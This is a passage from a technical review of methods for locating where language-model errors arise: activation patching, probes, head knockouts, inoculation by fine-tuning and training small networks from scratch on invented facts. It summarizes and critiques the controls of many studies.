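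When the facts are in the prompt, changing a name's vectors also affects the answer only up to a certain layer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) used chains of two to six invented facts about made-up names, which no model could have seen in training. The researchers replaced the vectors of one name with those of another. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers, and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in one model and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in a smaller one. As a control, they inserted a name from a different problem that didn't occur in the current prompt.

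*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found a similar limit on how late a change can affect the answer, this time in a model that reasons through a series of hidden vectors instead of written words. The researchers took two prompts with the same last input but different intermediate values and swapped a vector between them. The swap produced the other prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases at the start of the series, but in only 0.5% at the fifth reasoning vector.

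In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which the model identifies the correct linking entity early enough to use it. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on artificial facts. It always failed on two-step questions whose second fact it had seen in training only on its own, never as part of a two-step question.

Zhang and colleagues took questions of the kind the network could answer and replaced the linking entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, but it failed when the vector was replaced with random noise. The lower layers had therefore learned a reusable representation of the entity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers couldn't apply the second fact to this representation, because they had learned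 from single facts only how to turn a finished answer into output. Their main remedy was a network that runs the same layers twice, one of several redesigns discussed below.

### Answers that are present but not used

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* makes the clearest claims that a model has a value but doesn't use it. In one task, the prompt gives, for example, one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's value. In a second task, one key gets several values in turn and the model has to give the first. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B was right and, when it chose a wrong value, how often the last-layer probe described earlier found the right one (chance is about 2%).

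| Task | Filler tokens | Model right | Probe right on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first key | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Value of the first key | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% reported earlier is therefore the best of four results. In the other conditions, the probe couldn't find the right value in most errors, so the model may have lost much of the information before the last layer. Even in the best condition, a probe at layer 18, halfway up the network, was right only 8.3% of the time. The value may therefore have reached the last token too late for the model to use it, though a test of three layers can't show exactly when it arrived.

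To find out why the value went unused, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same keys and values. In the clean version, the filler was random. In the corrupted version, it repeated the wrong value 12 times. They then copied one attention or feed-forward update at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculated the recovery with the formula above. They tested about 160 pairs per model and replaced updates only in the last eight layers.

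| Model | Best attention updates | Feed-forward update in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.18, 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.36, 0.31 | −0.19 |

Attention updates from the clean run restored part of the margin in all three models. This suggests that the repeated wrong value interferes with late attention, so too little of the right value reaches the last token. No single update recovered more than about a third of the margin, so the fault probably involves several layers.

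The negative figures don't support the paper's further conclusion that late feed-forward updates corrupt the answer. If those updates had caused the errors, replacing them with clean ones should have raised the margin, but the margin fell. The corrupted run's updates were therefore better for the right answer than the clean ones. Feed-forward updates may oppose the right answer more strongly in clean runs, where that answer is already far ahead.

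Knocking out one attention head in layer 25 of Gemma improved the margin by 0.51, so that head had been pushing the model towards the wrong value. Knocking out another head, in layer 22, reduced the margin by 0.32.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens corrected nearly all the errors in some conditions. With 1,024 filler tokens on the first task, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. The model can evidently output the value when it is nearby. The researchers designed two controls, one that inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that restates the wrong value, but they report no results for either, so the repeated format might account for part of the improvement.

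Restating the value didn't help Llama 3.2 3B on the second task with 2,048 filler tokens, where accuracy was 0.3%. That model had often stopped producing any of the possible values, so it had a different problem. A new threshold corrected many of the yes/no answers above, but it wouldn't be enough to choose the right value from about 50.

### Right answers in failed reasoning

Written reasoning may also contain an answer that the model fails to use. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on school maths problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning but only 8.7% when it had to answer directly. They patched vectors from the reasoning runs into direct runs. For almost every problem, at least one patch led to the right answer, even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong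 one.

As with back-patching, the researchers could make many attempts on each problem. When they replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked. The content of the vectors therefore mattered in most cases, but about a fifth of the successes can be explained without it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended this to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the reasoning vectors that gave the right answer when patched, and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They then rotated the last vector of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Rotating the vector towards the average of the unsuccessful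 vectors instead lowered accuracy to 9%.

The researchers used the reference answers to sort the vectors, so these numbers don't show that the model had worked out the answers. Suppose that on a yes/no question, half the vectors push the model towards "yes" and half towards "no", regardless of which is right. Averaging the ones that gave the right answer would still produce a direction towards the right answer. Without the reference answers, the method stopped working. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, and using a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone didn't help either.

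### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Some errors happen because a model answers when it should have declined. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced one mechanism behind such errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a kind of transcoder to find features they could interpret and change one at a time.

Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, features for known people or known answers suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

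This can go wrong if the model recognises a name but can't recall the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. This error is consistent with the familiar name suppressing the refusal and the model supplying a plausible title instead.

The experiment with Batkin shows that these features can turn a refusal into an invented answer, but not how many of the model's ordinary errors arise this way. The researchers examined only a few prompts, and the transcoder is an approximation that leaves out part of what the model does.

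### A signal that predicts errors without controlling them

Changing a pattern that predicts errors often doesn't correct them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning on maths problems would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.787 after the first reasoning step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the text of that step. With only 89 traces, the probe's true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.84.

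They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. The figures are accuracies before and after each change. Different tests used different problems.

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the probe's error direction while the model writes, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Letting the probe choose among 12 attempts | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
| Asking the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
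| Replacing vectors with ones from a correct attempt | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Using an equal blend of the two vectors | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Subtracting the error direction on problems with mixed results, best setting | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are consistent with this, but several of the tests don't address whether the signal is causal. Choosing among finished attempts, for example, requires only a signal that predicts which are right. The probe chose poorly, and a majority vote among the 12 attempts did much better, at 75% for both models. Its poor choices suggest that the probe detects hard problems better than it detects bad attempts. For attempts at the same problem, the reported difference in probe scores corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, if the scores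 follow bell curves of equal width.

The rise from 33% to 47% in the 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a causal role, because all the percentages for that test would fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the change corrected only two more answers. But it means the experiments haven't ruled out a causal role.

They may also have changed the wrong direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a probe's weights partly cancel noise, so they don't generally point from the average wrong vector to the average right one. Removing the direction given by the weights could leave much of the relevant difference in place.

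### Controls in the physics study

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, give a good example of how to check a knockout. They wrote four versions of each physics problem, differing only in an irrelevant detail. One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. The answer is 36 joules whatever the area, but changing the area from 10 to 80 square metres lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the right answer by a factor of about 2.8.

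For the knockout, they chose 20 sets of problems in which the irrelevant number had the same unit as the answer and strongly affected the model. They disabled four attention heads in layer 16 and measured how much of the drop in the answer's log-probability disappeared. They then ran five comparisons on the same problems:

| Change | What it tests | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the four heads | the suspected mechanism | 187% |
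| Random changes of equal size in the same place | whether any disturbance would work | 2% |
| The same knockout at another layer | whether the location matters | 37% |
| Values from an unrelated problem | whether any replacement would work | −4% |
| Values from a problem with the same answer | whether the effect depends on the answer | 41% |
| Values from a problem whose irrelevant number had little effect | whether the effect is specific to sensitive problems | 59% |

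As a sixth check, they tested the model on 40 other sets of problems. Accuracy was 70.0% before the knockout and 71.3% after it, so disabling the heads didn't damage the model in general.

The random changes and the unrelated donor make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but the other controls are less reassuring. Mishra and colleagues divide the last donor's 59% by the 185% that one of the heads achieved alone, and conclude that about two thirds of the effect is specific to sensitive problems. But 100% would have been enough to remove the whole drop, and the last donor removed more than half of it when it should have had little effect.

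The 187% also means that the knockout more than reversed the drop. A drop of 2 would become a rise of 1.74, so on average the model became more confident with the irrelevant number than in the original version. When the researchers capped each set of problems at 100%, the average was 97%. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or in a DeepSeek reasoning model.

The study measures changes in confidence, so cancelling those changes doesn't necessarily correct an answer. In one problem, the correct answer is a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, and the text mentions an irrelevant torque of 6.9. Qwen answered 6.84, but it also got the other three versions of the problem wrong. Removing the influence of the irrelevant number would leave whatever caused those errors.

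Experiments that disable many heads at once also need a comparison with disabling the same number of random heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) disabled 25 heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test fell from 29.3% to 12.1%. Disabling 25 random heads lowered it to 25.5%, so about 4 of the 17 points could reflect the loss of any 25 heads. On a reading-comprehension test, disabling random heads didn't lower the score, while disabling the retrieval heads lowered it from 31.7 to 26.4.

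### Unnatural inputs

Patching can create combinations of vectors that never occur in a normal run. The layers above may then produce nonsense, even if the inserted vector contains the right information. Yuan and colleagues' blends probably had this problem. In the smaller model, full replacement with vectors from a correct attempt left 35% of the answers right, but an equal blend of old and new vectors left none. If only the content of the new vectors mattered, the blend shouldn't do so much worse than full replacement. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the signal has no causal role.

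An unnatural input can also make a patch seem more effective than it is. A large disturbance may change a wrong answer to the right one by chance, especially when there are few options. This may explain why some of Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas's random vectors worked.

Researchers can reduce these risks by taking the donor vector from the same layer and a similar prompt, and by keeping its length close to that of the vector it replaces. They should also compare the real donor with one that is just as natural but has the wrong content, as Shi did with the old country. Random noise is a weaker control because it is unnatural and also lacks the right content.

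### Backup routes

A knockout may not change the answer because the model has another route to it. Suppose the margin is −1 with two groups of heads disabled, and each group adds 3. With both active, the margin is 5. Disabling either group leaves a margin of 2, so the answer stays the same and neither group seems to matter. Disabling both lowers the margin to −1 and changes the answer.

Real models seem to have alternative routes to an answer. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models still answered some two-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact. *Wrong Before Right (2026)* reports that late layers can correct errors that appear in the middle of the network, and that weakening those layers exposes the errors. A wrong candidate in a middle layer therefore isn't enough to explain a wrong answer, since the same candidate may appear in runs that produce the right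 one.

An error can also have more than one cause. Suppose two faults each subtract 3 from a margin that would otherwise be 2, leaving it at −4. Repairing one fault raises the margin to −1, so the answer is still wrong, while repairing both restores the right answer. A researcher who checked only the answer, and not the margin, would dismiss the first repair even though it removed half the problem.

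## Further training on a few examples as a test of the data

Patching and knockouts can show where in a model an error arises, but not whether the training data or the model's design caused it. One way to investigate this with little compute is to train the model a little more, on examples of the kind it gets wrong. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed this test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* and compared it to vaccination, because it exposes the model to a small amount of the data it fails on.

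The few examples come from a challenge set, a collection of questions altered so that models fail but people don't. In Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang published in 2017, many passages end with an extra, misleading sentence. One passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the extra sentence says that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model that mostly matches words may answer Jeff Dean when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII.

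### The three outcomes

The test has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, then measure its score on the original test and on the challenge set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples (at most 1,000 in this study), and stop when the score on separate original questions no longer improves.
3. Measure both scores again, using challenge questions that were not in the training examples.

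Suppose a model scores 85 on the original test and 50 on the challenge set, a gap of 35 points. These invented scores illustrate the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Original score after | Challenge score after | Share of the gap closed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are good | 84 | 82 | 91% | The original training data lacked such cases |
| Nothing changes | 85 | 51 | 3% | This family of models can't handle such cases |
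| The original score falls | 73 | 80 | 86% | The two sets differ in some other way |

The share of the gap closed is the gain on the challenge set divided by 35, the gap before the extra training. The score on the original test set is held at its value from before that training, because otherwise a drop in it would count as progress.

If both scores are good after the further training, the error looks like a data problem. If the training changes nothing, it may be an architecture problem. Despite its name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is a different method, which brings out an unwanted trait during training to suppress it later.

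### Results on six challenge sets

Liu and colleagues applied the test to Adversarial SQuAD and to five challenge sets for natural language inference. In that task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They used ESIM and a simpler attention model for inference, and BiDAF and QANet for reading comprehension.

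| Challenge set | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Both scores good; 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Both scores good; 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Almost no change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | Almost no change |
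| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Gap closed with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (the simpler model), but the original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence after the passage | 400 examples closed about 60% of BiDAF's gap, but the original score fell by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the original training data for the inference models, so their quick recovery on the first two sets is good evidence against a deep fault in the design. But it's weak evidence that the models understand better, because a model could recover just by learning to ignore the phrase "and true is true".

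The two sets with almost no change are also hard to interpret. ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on length mismatch than on the original test, so it had little room to improve. The result for spelling errors is more informative because a version of ESIM that also took each word's letters as input did no better, so the difficulty goes beyond failing to recognize misspelled words.

### Learning the challenge set's quirks

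It seems unlikely that a network could learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the numerical set and found that three rules correctly label 82% of it without any arithmetic:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

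Adversarial SQuAD also has a quirk in that the misleading sentence always comes last. A model can do well by ignoring the last sentence, but this would hurt it on ordinary passages where that sentence contains the answer.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this by shuffling the sentences of each passage. They also compared three ways of choosing the training examples: at random, only from passages with a misleading sentence, and by how ambiguous they were for the model. To measure ambiguity, they trained the model on the challenge set for five rounds and recorded how much each answer overlapped with the reference answer. They then chose the examples whose overlap varied most. The table gives the overlap scores of their model, a small transformer called ELECTRA.

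| Extra training examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with a misleading sentence | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

After further training on random examples, the model gained 10.3 points on the challenge set, but only 4.9 when the sentences were shuffled. With the most ambiguous examples, it gained 12.4 points, but only 7.0 when the sentences were shuffled. About half of the improvement therefore seems to depend on sentence order.

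Choosing ambiguous examples gave the highest challenge score with the fewest examples. Chen and Tanrikulu also say that it lowers scores on other tests less than random selection does, but the model lost 2.7 points on SQuAD and 2.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 2.1 and 1.8 for random examples. They don't describe keeping any challenge questions separate for testing. If they kept none separate, 28% of the 1,787 test questions had also been training examples, and the model had a lot of room to improve on those questions.

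A stricter test makes the training and test examples differ in a controlled way. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) generated about 600,000 examples with numbers, such as inferring that a marriage lasted more than 2 years if it lasted more than 7. A BERT model trained on one range of numbers did poorly on numbers outside that range. A random split would probably have hidden this, because the training and test examples would have had similar numbers.

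The test also needs a control run with ordinary examples. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) measured the share of their score that code-writing models lost when the task descriptions or code they received were altered. The average loss was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered examples, and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered ones, so most of the improvement didn't require altered examples.

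### Why the original score can fall

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to questions about tables. The model, the BERT-like RoBERTa, received a Wikipedia fact box and a statement about it, and chose one of the same three labels. For example, the box for the album *Breakfast in America* gives its release date as 29 March 1979, which contradicts the statement that it came out at the end of 1979.

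One experiment changed the statements, and another changed facts in the tables. Some changes reversed the correct label, and others did not. The results table shows accuracy before and after training on 300 changed examples.

| Test examples | Training on changed statements | Training on changed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Full original test | 74.9% → 67.2% | 74.9% → 67.3% |
| Original versions of the changed examples | 68.9% → 68.4% | 72.0% → 65.6% |
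| Changed, with the label reversed | 51.5% → 57.5% | 44.0% → 52.1% |
| Changed, with the same label | 69.6% → 66.3% | 69.7% → 74.2% |

Both experiments had the third outcome, though the gains on the challenge examples were modest. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model relies on superficial patterns in the original data that don't hold in the changed examples.

For the changed statements, a simpler explanation may be that the model learned to avoid the answer "neutral", because none of them had that label. Accuracy hardly fell on the original versions of these statements, none of which were neutral either. If a third of the full test was neutral, accuracy on that third must have dropped by more than 20 points. Liu and colleagues warned that the method is uninformative when one label dominates the challenge set, and a missing label causes a similar problem. Avoiding "neutral" can't be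 the main explanation for the changed tables, because accuracy also fell by 6.4 points on examples that weren't neutral.

A fall in the original score depends on the model as well as on how the two datasets differ. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied how "not" reverses an inference. For example, holding flowers entails holding plants, so not holding plants entails not holding flowers. They first trained BERT and ESIM on SNLI, a collection of inference examples, only 38 of which had a negation in both sentences. They then trained the models on some of their own negated examples. This extra training included none of the word pairs in the test, such as "plants" and "flowers".

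| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Negated examples before | Negated examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 90.0% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 56.9% | 39.4% | 96.2% |

BERT kept its original skill while ESIM lost much of it, although both were trained on the same two datasets. Concluding from ESIM's loss that the datasets conflict would have been wrong for BERT.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the skill. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that fine-tuning hurts other tasks by activating conflicting pathways, without destroying the parts that solve those tasks. If so, some of the lost accuracy might be recoverable without retraining.

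### Why a score may fail to improve

A model with an adequate architecture can still fail the test. When Geiger and colleagues left out all pretraining, BERT reached only 62.3% on the negated examples and ESIM 35.5%, where guessing would give 50%. With pretraining, but still without SNLI, the two models reached 96.7% and 98.0%. The architectures were the same, so the difference must come from what the models learned in pretraining.

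The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, also matters. Gupta and colleagues tried three rates, and the two higher ones didn't work. If they had tried only those two, they could have mistaken a bad setting for a fault in the model. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and reported the one with the best challenge score. Choosing the best score makes their successes look slightly too good, but it strengthens the two results that showed almost no change.

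The model may also fail because it is too small. A larger model with the same architecture might succeed, so attributing the failure to the whole model family requires repeating the test at several sizes.

Finally, further training may teach a model facts that it can't yet use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on individual facts, such as which protein is found in embryos and which drug targets that protein. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B could recall 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that required combining two of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter version correctly answered 7.8%, so size helped little.

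Copying the subject's hidden vector from one layer to another raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 50.4%. This is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best, as Biran and colleagues did with back-patching. More convincingly, they nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy with a new training objective that made the subject's vector in a middle layer more like its vector in a later one. The architecture stayed the same, so the new training corrected errors that ordinary fine-tuning had not.

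### Comparing hidden vectors before and after

The two scores can't show whether a model has gained an ability, found a shortcut or started to use information it already had. To find out, a researcher can run the same questions through the model before and after the extra training, then use a probe to test whether the vectors contain what a correct solution needs, such as which sentence is the supporting fact. The researcher can also remove suspected quirks in the data, for example by moving the misleading sentence.

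| Explanation | Probe before | Probe after | Answers without the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | poor | good | still right |
| Better use of existing information | good | good | still right |
| New shortcut | poor or good | poor or good | often wrong |

A probe finds only correlations, so the next step should be patching, which inserts vectors from the retrained model into the old one. If this corrects the old model's answers, the inserted vectors carry at least part of the improvement.

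Measuring how far fine-tuning has moved a model's vectors doesn't show whether the change helped the model answer correctly. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on inference examples and found that its vectors in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the old ones. After a separate network broke the vectors down into many simpler features, the similarity was only 0.557. But that network had learned its features from the old model, so part of the difference may come from applying it to the fine-tuned one. A clear difference may also mainly reflect the subject of the training examples, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves traces of that topic in the difference between the old and new vectors.

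Geiger and colleagues examined BERT's internal representations after training it on negation. They found that BERT represented the relation between the two words and, on large subsets of the examples, used it as a correct algorithm would. This is good evidence that BERT wasn't merely using a shortcut, but they didn't examine the model before the training, so the representation may already have been there.

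The closest study of a current language model is Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026). He fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 questions asking whether a human or an AI wrote a German news text. In the control runs, he left these questions out or gave them random labels. The table shows how well the answers separated AI texts from human ones. The AUROCs are approximate conversions from his measure, d′.

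| Test texts | No such questions | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from the same source | 0.42 | 0.54 | over 0.99 |
| Local newspaper articles | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Chat messages | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The vectors already contained the information before the training, although the first three rows look like a new ability. Probes could tell AI texts from human ones about as well before the training as after it. On the chat messages, a probe still had an AUROC of about 0.82 after the training, while the model's answers were worse than guessing.

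Laubrock traced this failure to a shortcut the model had learned, a signal that works for news but misleads on chats. He trained a probe on the original model to recognize AI-written news, then applied it to the chats, where it also tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI-written ones. The retrained model's answers correlated with the probe's scores (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels).

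He also used patching to compare models before and after general fine-tuning on example dialogues. The models had to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Before fine-tuning, probes detected the truth perfectly in OLMo 2 and in Apertus, another open model, but both models answered poorly. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's vectors for the statement into the original model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In Apertus, the statement's vectors produced at most 23%, while the vectors for the tokens after it produced 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, but in Apertus it had mainly changed how the model processed the tokens that followed.

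A model can also keep an old shortcut after training that seems to remove it. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name on 58.8% of questions. Adding examples with changed names to the fine-tuning data cut this to 10.9%, and accuracy with the original names was slightly higher (87.5%, compared with 86.4%).

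Khan and colleagues conclude that the new version still reads the misplaced names and that the descriptions normally outweigh them, although these scores suggested that the added data had fixed the problem. When they stopped the new version from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, it followed the misplaced names on 55.9% of a sample of 320 questions, up from 11.2%. The increase is partly due to the test itself, because a model that can't use the descriptions has little other information to use. Reading the names is also useful when there are no descriptions, and the new version still answered 83.0% of such questions correctly.

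The shortcut was a bigger problem on unfamiliar kinds of question. A second model, trained with changed names on only two of the four kinds, followed misplaced names on 9.2% of questions of those kinds and 27.3% of the others.

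## Training from scratch with the data or the design changed

Further training starts from an existing model, so its result depends partly on what that model learned before, which the researcher may not know. Training new networks from scratch avoids this problem. To separate the effects of the training text and the network's design, researchers change one and keep the other fixed. The comparison of BERT with GPT-2 couldn't separate them because those models differed in both.

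Training a large language model many times over would cost too much, so most of these experiments use small networks and invented facts. Invented facts also guarantee that the network hasn't learned the answers anywhere else.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography stating their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later mentions her job at Meta Platforms. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

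When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the network could recite the biographies almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of a fact from the preceding text with more than 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A network with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies, so neither a small network nor too little repetition explains the failure.

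Changing the training text made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies, different wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five biographies, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, different wording and random order | 96.6% |
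| One biography in the standard order, plus questions about half the people from the start | 86.6% |

To find out where the network stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the last layer's vectors at several points in each biography. With one biography per person, a probe's accuracy at identifying the employer was only about 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies per person, accuracy was already nearly 100% before the first fact in the text.

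The first network had therefore associated the employer with everything that came before it, roughly as "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question gives only the name, which isn't enough to recall the employer this way. The birth date, which always came right after the name, was the easiest fact to recall, at 33%. The second network had associated each fact with the name itself. Another set of probes, which received only the name, did about as well as the fine-tuned networks did on the questions.

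The error came from the training data, since changing only the text removed it. The probes don't prove that the change in storage corrected the answers, because the new text could have had other effects. Patching the name's vector from the second network into the first wouldn't easily show whether it did, because separately trained networks use different directions for the same information.

The result could also explain why a model can't recall some facts it has encoded. The single-biography network would pass Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts almost every time and still fail most of the questions. Some apparent failures of access may therefore come from the training data, and a better prompt may not fix them.

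Rewording the biographies of some people can improve a network's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the network only on questions about these new people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. The network seems to learn to associate facts with names from the people with varied biographies, and to apply this to the others.

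Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-like network to fill in missing words in the biographies. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors but did badly on most other facts. They argue that this is because a missing word is often easiest to predict from its neighbour. "Bellevue", for example, is easier to guess from "WA" than from a person's name. This comparison is better controlled than the one between BERT and GPT-2 because the training text is the same. But the attention pattern and the training task both changed, and the explanation mostly concerns the task.

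### Two-step questions and shared layers

Some failures on two-step questions persist however many examples of the same kind the training data contains. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on data that included every fact on its own, plus two-step combinations of 95% of the facts, about seven for every fact. The other 5%, called isolated facts here, appeared only on their own.

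The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the non-isolated facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But on questions that combined two isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Using more entities, more two-step examples per fact or larger networks did not improve that accuracy.

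To see how the network answered the questions it got right, the researchers used the logit lens and patching, with donor vectors from runs in which one input token was different. They found a two-step circuit:

1. Up to layer 5, the network looks up the first fact and stores the linking entity at the token for the first relation.
2. The token for the second relation keeps that relation available until layer 5.
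3. The remaining layers combine the two and look up the second fact.

The second lookup happens in different layers from the first, so those layers need their own copy of the fact. Training does not reward storing that copy for an isolated fact, because the fact never appears as a second step. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the linking entity and the second relation were both present at layer 5 when the network failed, so the error must arise in the upper layers.

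A second task supports this explanation. When the network had to compare two entities, for example by age, it also succeeded with isolated facts. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

If this explanation is right, sharing parameters between the early and late layers should also help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same parameters as the first four, so that a fact stored in one half was available in the other. The network then learned to answer questions about isolated facts, though much more slowly than questions about the other facts. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, since sharing parameters leaves the network with fewer of them.

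In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers several times. Two loops were enough for some success with isolated facts, and four made learning faster, taking about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000. A standard eight-layer network, which uses as much computation as two loops, stayed at zero accuracy. The logit lens showed the linking entity in that network, but not the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, described earlier, also arrived at running the same layers twice.

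These results are good evidence of an architecture problem, but whether to call it one depends on what counts as suitable training data. Adding two-step examples that use the isolated facts should also help the standard network, because those facts would then no longer be isolated. For real knowledge, such examples would have to cover a vast number of facts, whereas the looped design requires less coverage.

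### When the redesign fails

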